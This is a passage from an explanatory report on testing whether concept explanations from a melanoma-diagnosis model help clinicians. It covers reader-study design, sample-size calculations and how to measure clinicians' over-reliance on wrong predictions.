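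It is also not always clear whether a concept is incorrect. In the 2024 melanoma study, the features chosen by the model and by a clinician had an average overlap of 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two clinicians. A model can therefore agree with clinicians as well as they agree with one another and still give an explanation that many of them dispute.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by writing explanations by hand. Gallée and colleagues describe an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that included justifications written by people for a system's answers to questions. The experiment's explanations improved people's performance when the system was right but worsened it when the system was wrong. Better wording may therefore do little to prevent over-reliance, since a well-written argument for a wrong answer can be persuasive.

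Handwritten explanations could still save a developer money. Before paying for thousands of concept labels, the developer could ask a specialist to write accurate concept explanations for a few dozen images, then test whether the specialist's colleagues diagnose those images better with the explanations. If the handwritten explanations don't help, a model's less accurate ones probably won't either. If they do help, the developer still has to test the finished model, because the result shows only that accurate explanations can help.

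### How to run a fair reader study

Each clinician should see the same model's predictions both with and without explanations. Half should start with the explanations and half without, so that practice affects both conditions equally. In the melanoma studies, explanations always came last. Using separate sets of images of similar difficulty would also keep clinicians from remembering images they had already seen, provided that each set appears with explanations for some clinicians and without them for others.

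The number of readers depends on how much their results vary. In the 2025 melanoma study, the change in accuracy varied between dermatologists with a standard deviation of about 9.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of *d* points, a similar study needs about

readers = (2.8 × 9.7 / *d*)².

By this calculation, a study needs 82 readers to reliably detect a change of 3 points and 184 to detect a change of 2 points. A study with six readers could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, which is larger than the effect of explanations in either melanoma study. Showing each reader more images would reduce the number of readers needed, but Chanda and colleagues found in a pilot that more than 20 images made participants tired.

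The study also needs enough wrong predictions. A model with 86.5% accuracy makes about two mistakes in 16 images, which is too few to show much about how a clinician responds to them. The developer can include more mistakes on purpose, report the results for correct and incorrect predictions separately, and then combine the two sets of results using the formula at the start of this section and the model's real accuracy. However, clinicians who notice many mistakes may become more suspicious of the model than they would be in practice.

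To measure over-reliance, the developer also needs to know what each clinician would have decided alone. Suppose a clinician sees 20 wrong predictions, and would have diagnosed 12 of those images correctly without help. With the model, the clinician gets five of the 12 wrong, so the over-reliance rate is 5/12, or 42%. The other eight images don't count, because the clinician would have been wrong anyway. The 63% and 67.9% agreement with wrong predictions in the 2024 melanoma study include such images, so they overstate over-reliance. Clinicians in that study first diagnosed without help, and those diagnoses could be used to make a better estimate.

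Finally, experts should label the concepts in the study images, so that the developer can tell whether clinicians respond differently to correct and incorrect explanations. At the reading speeds assumed earlier, one expert could check 48 images for 18 features in just over an hour, which is little time compared with labelling a training set. The clinicians would spend more time than the expert. Chanda and colleagues told participants to expect 10 to 12 minutes per session, so two sessions for 82 readers would take about 30 hours in total, still less than one reader would need to build a probe set for a single rare concept.
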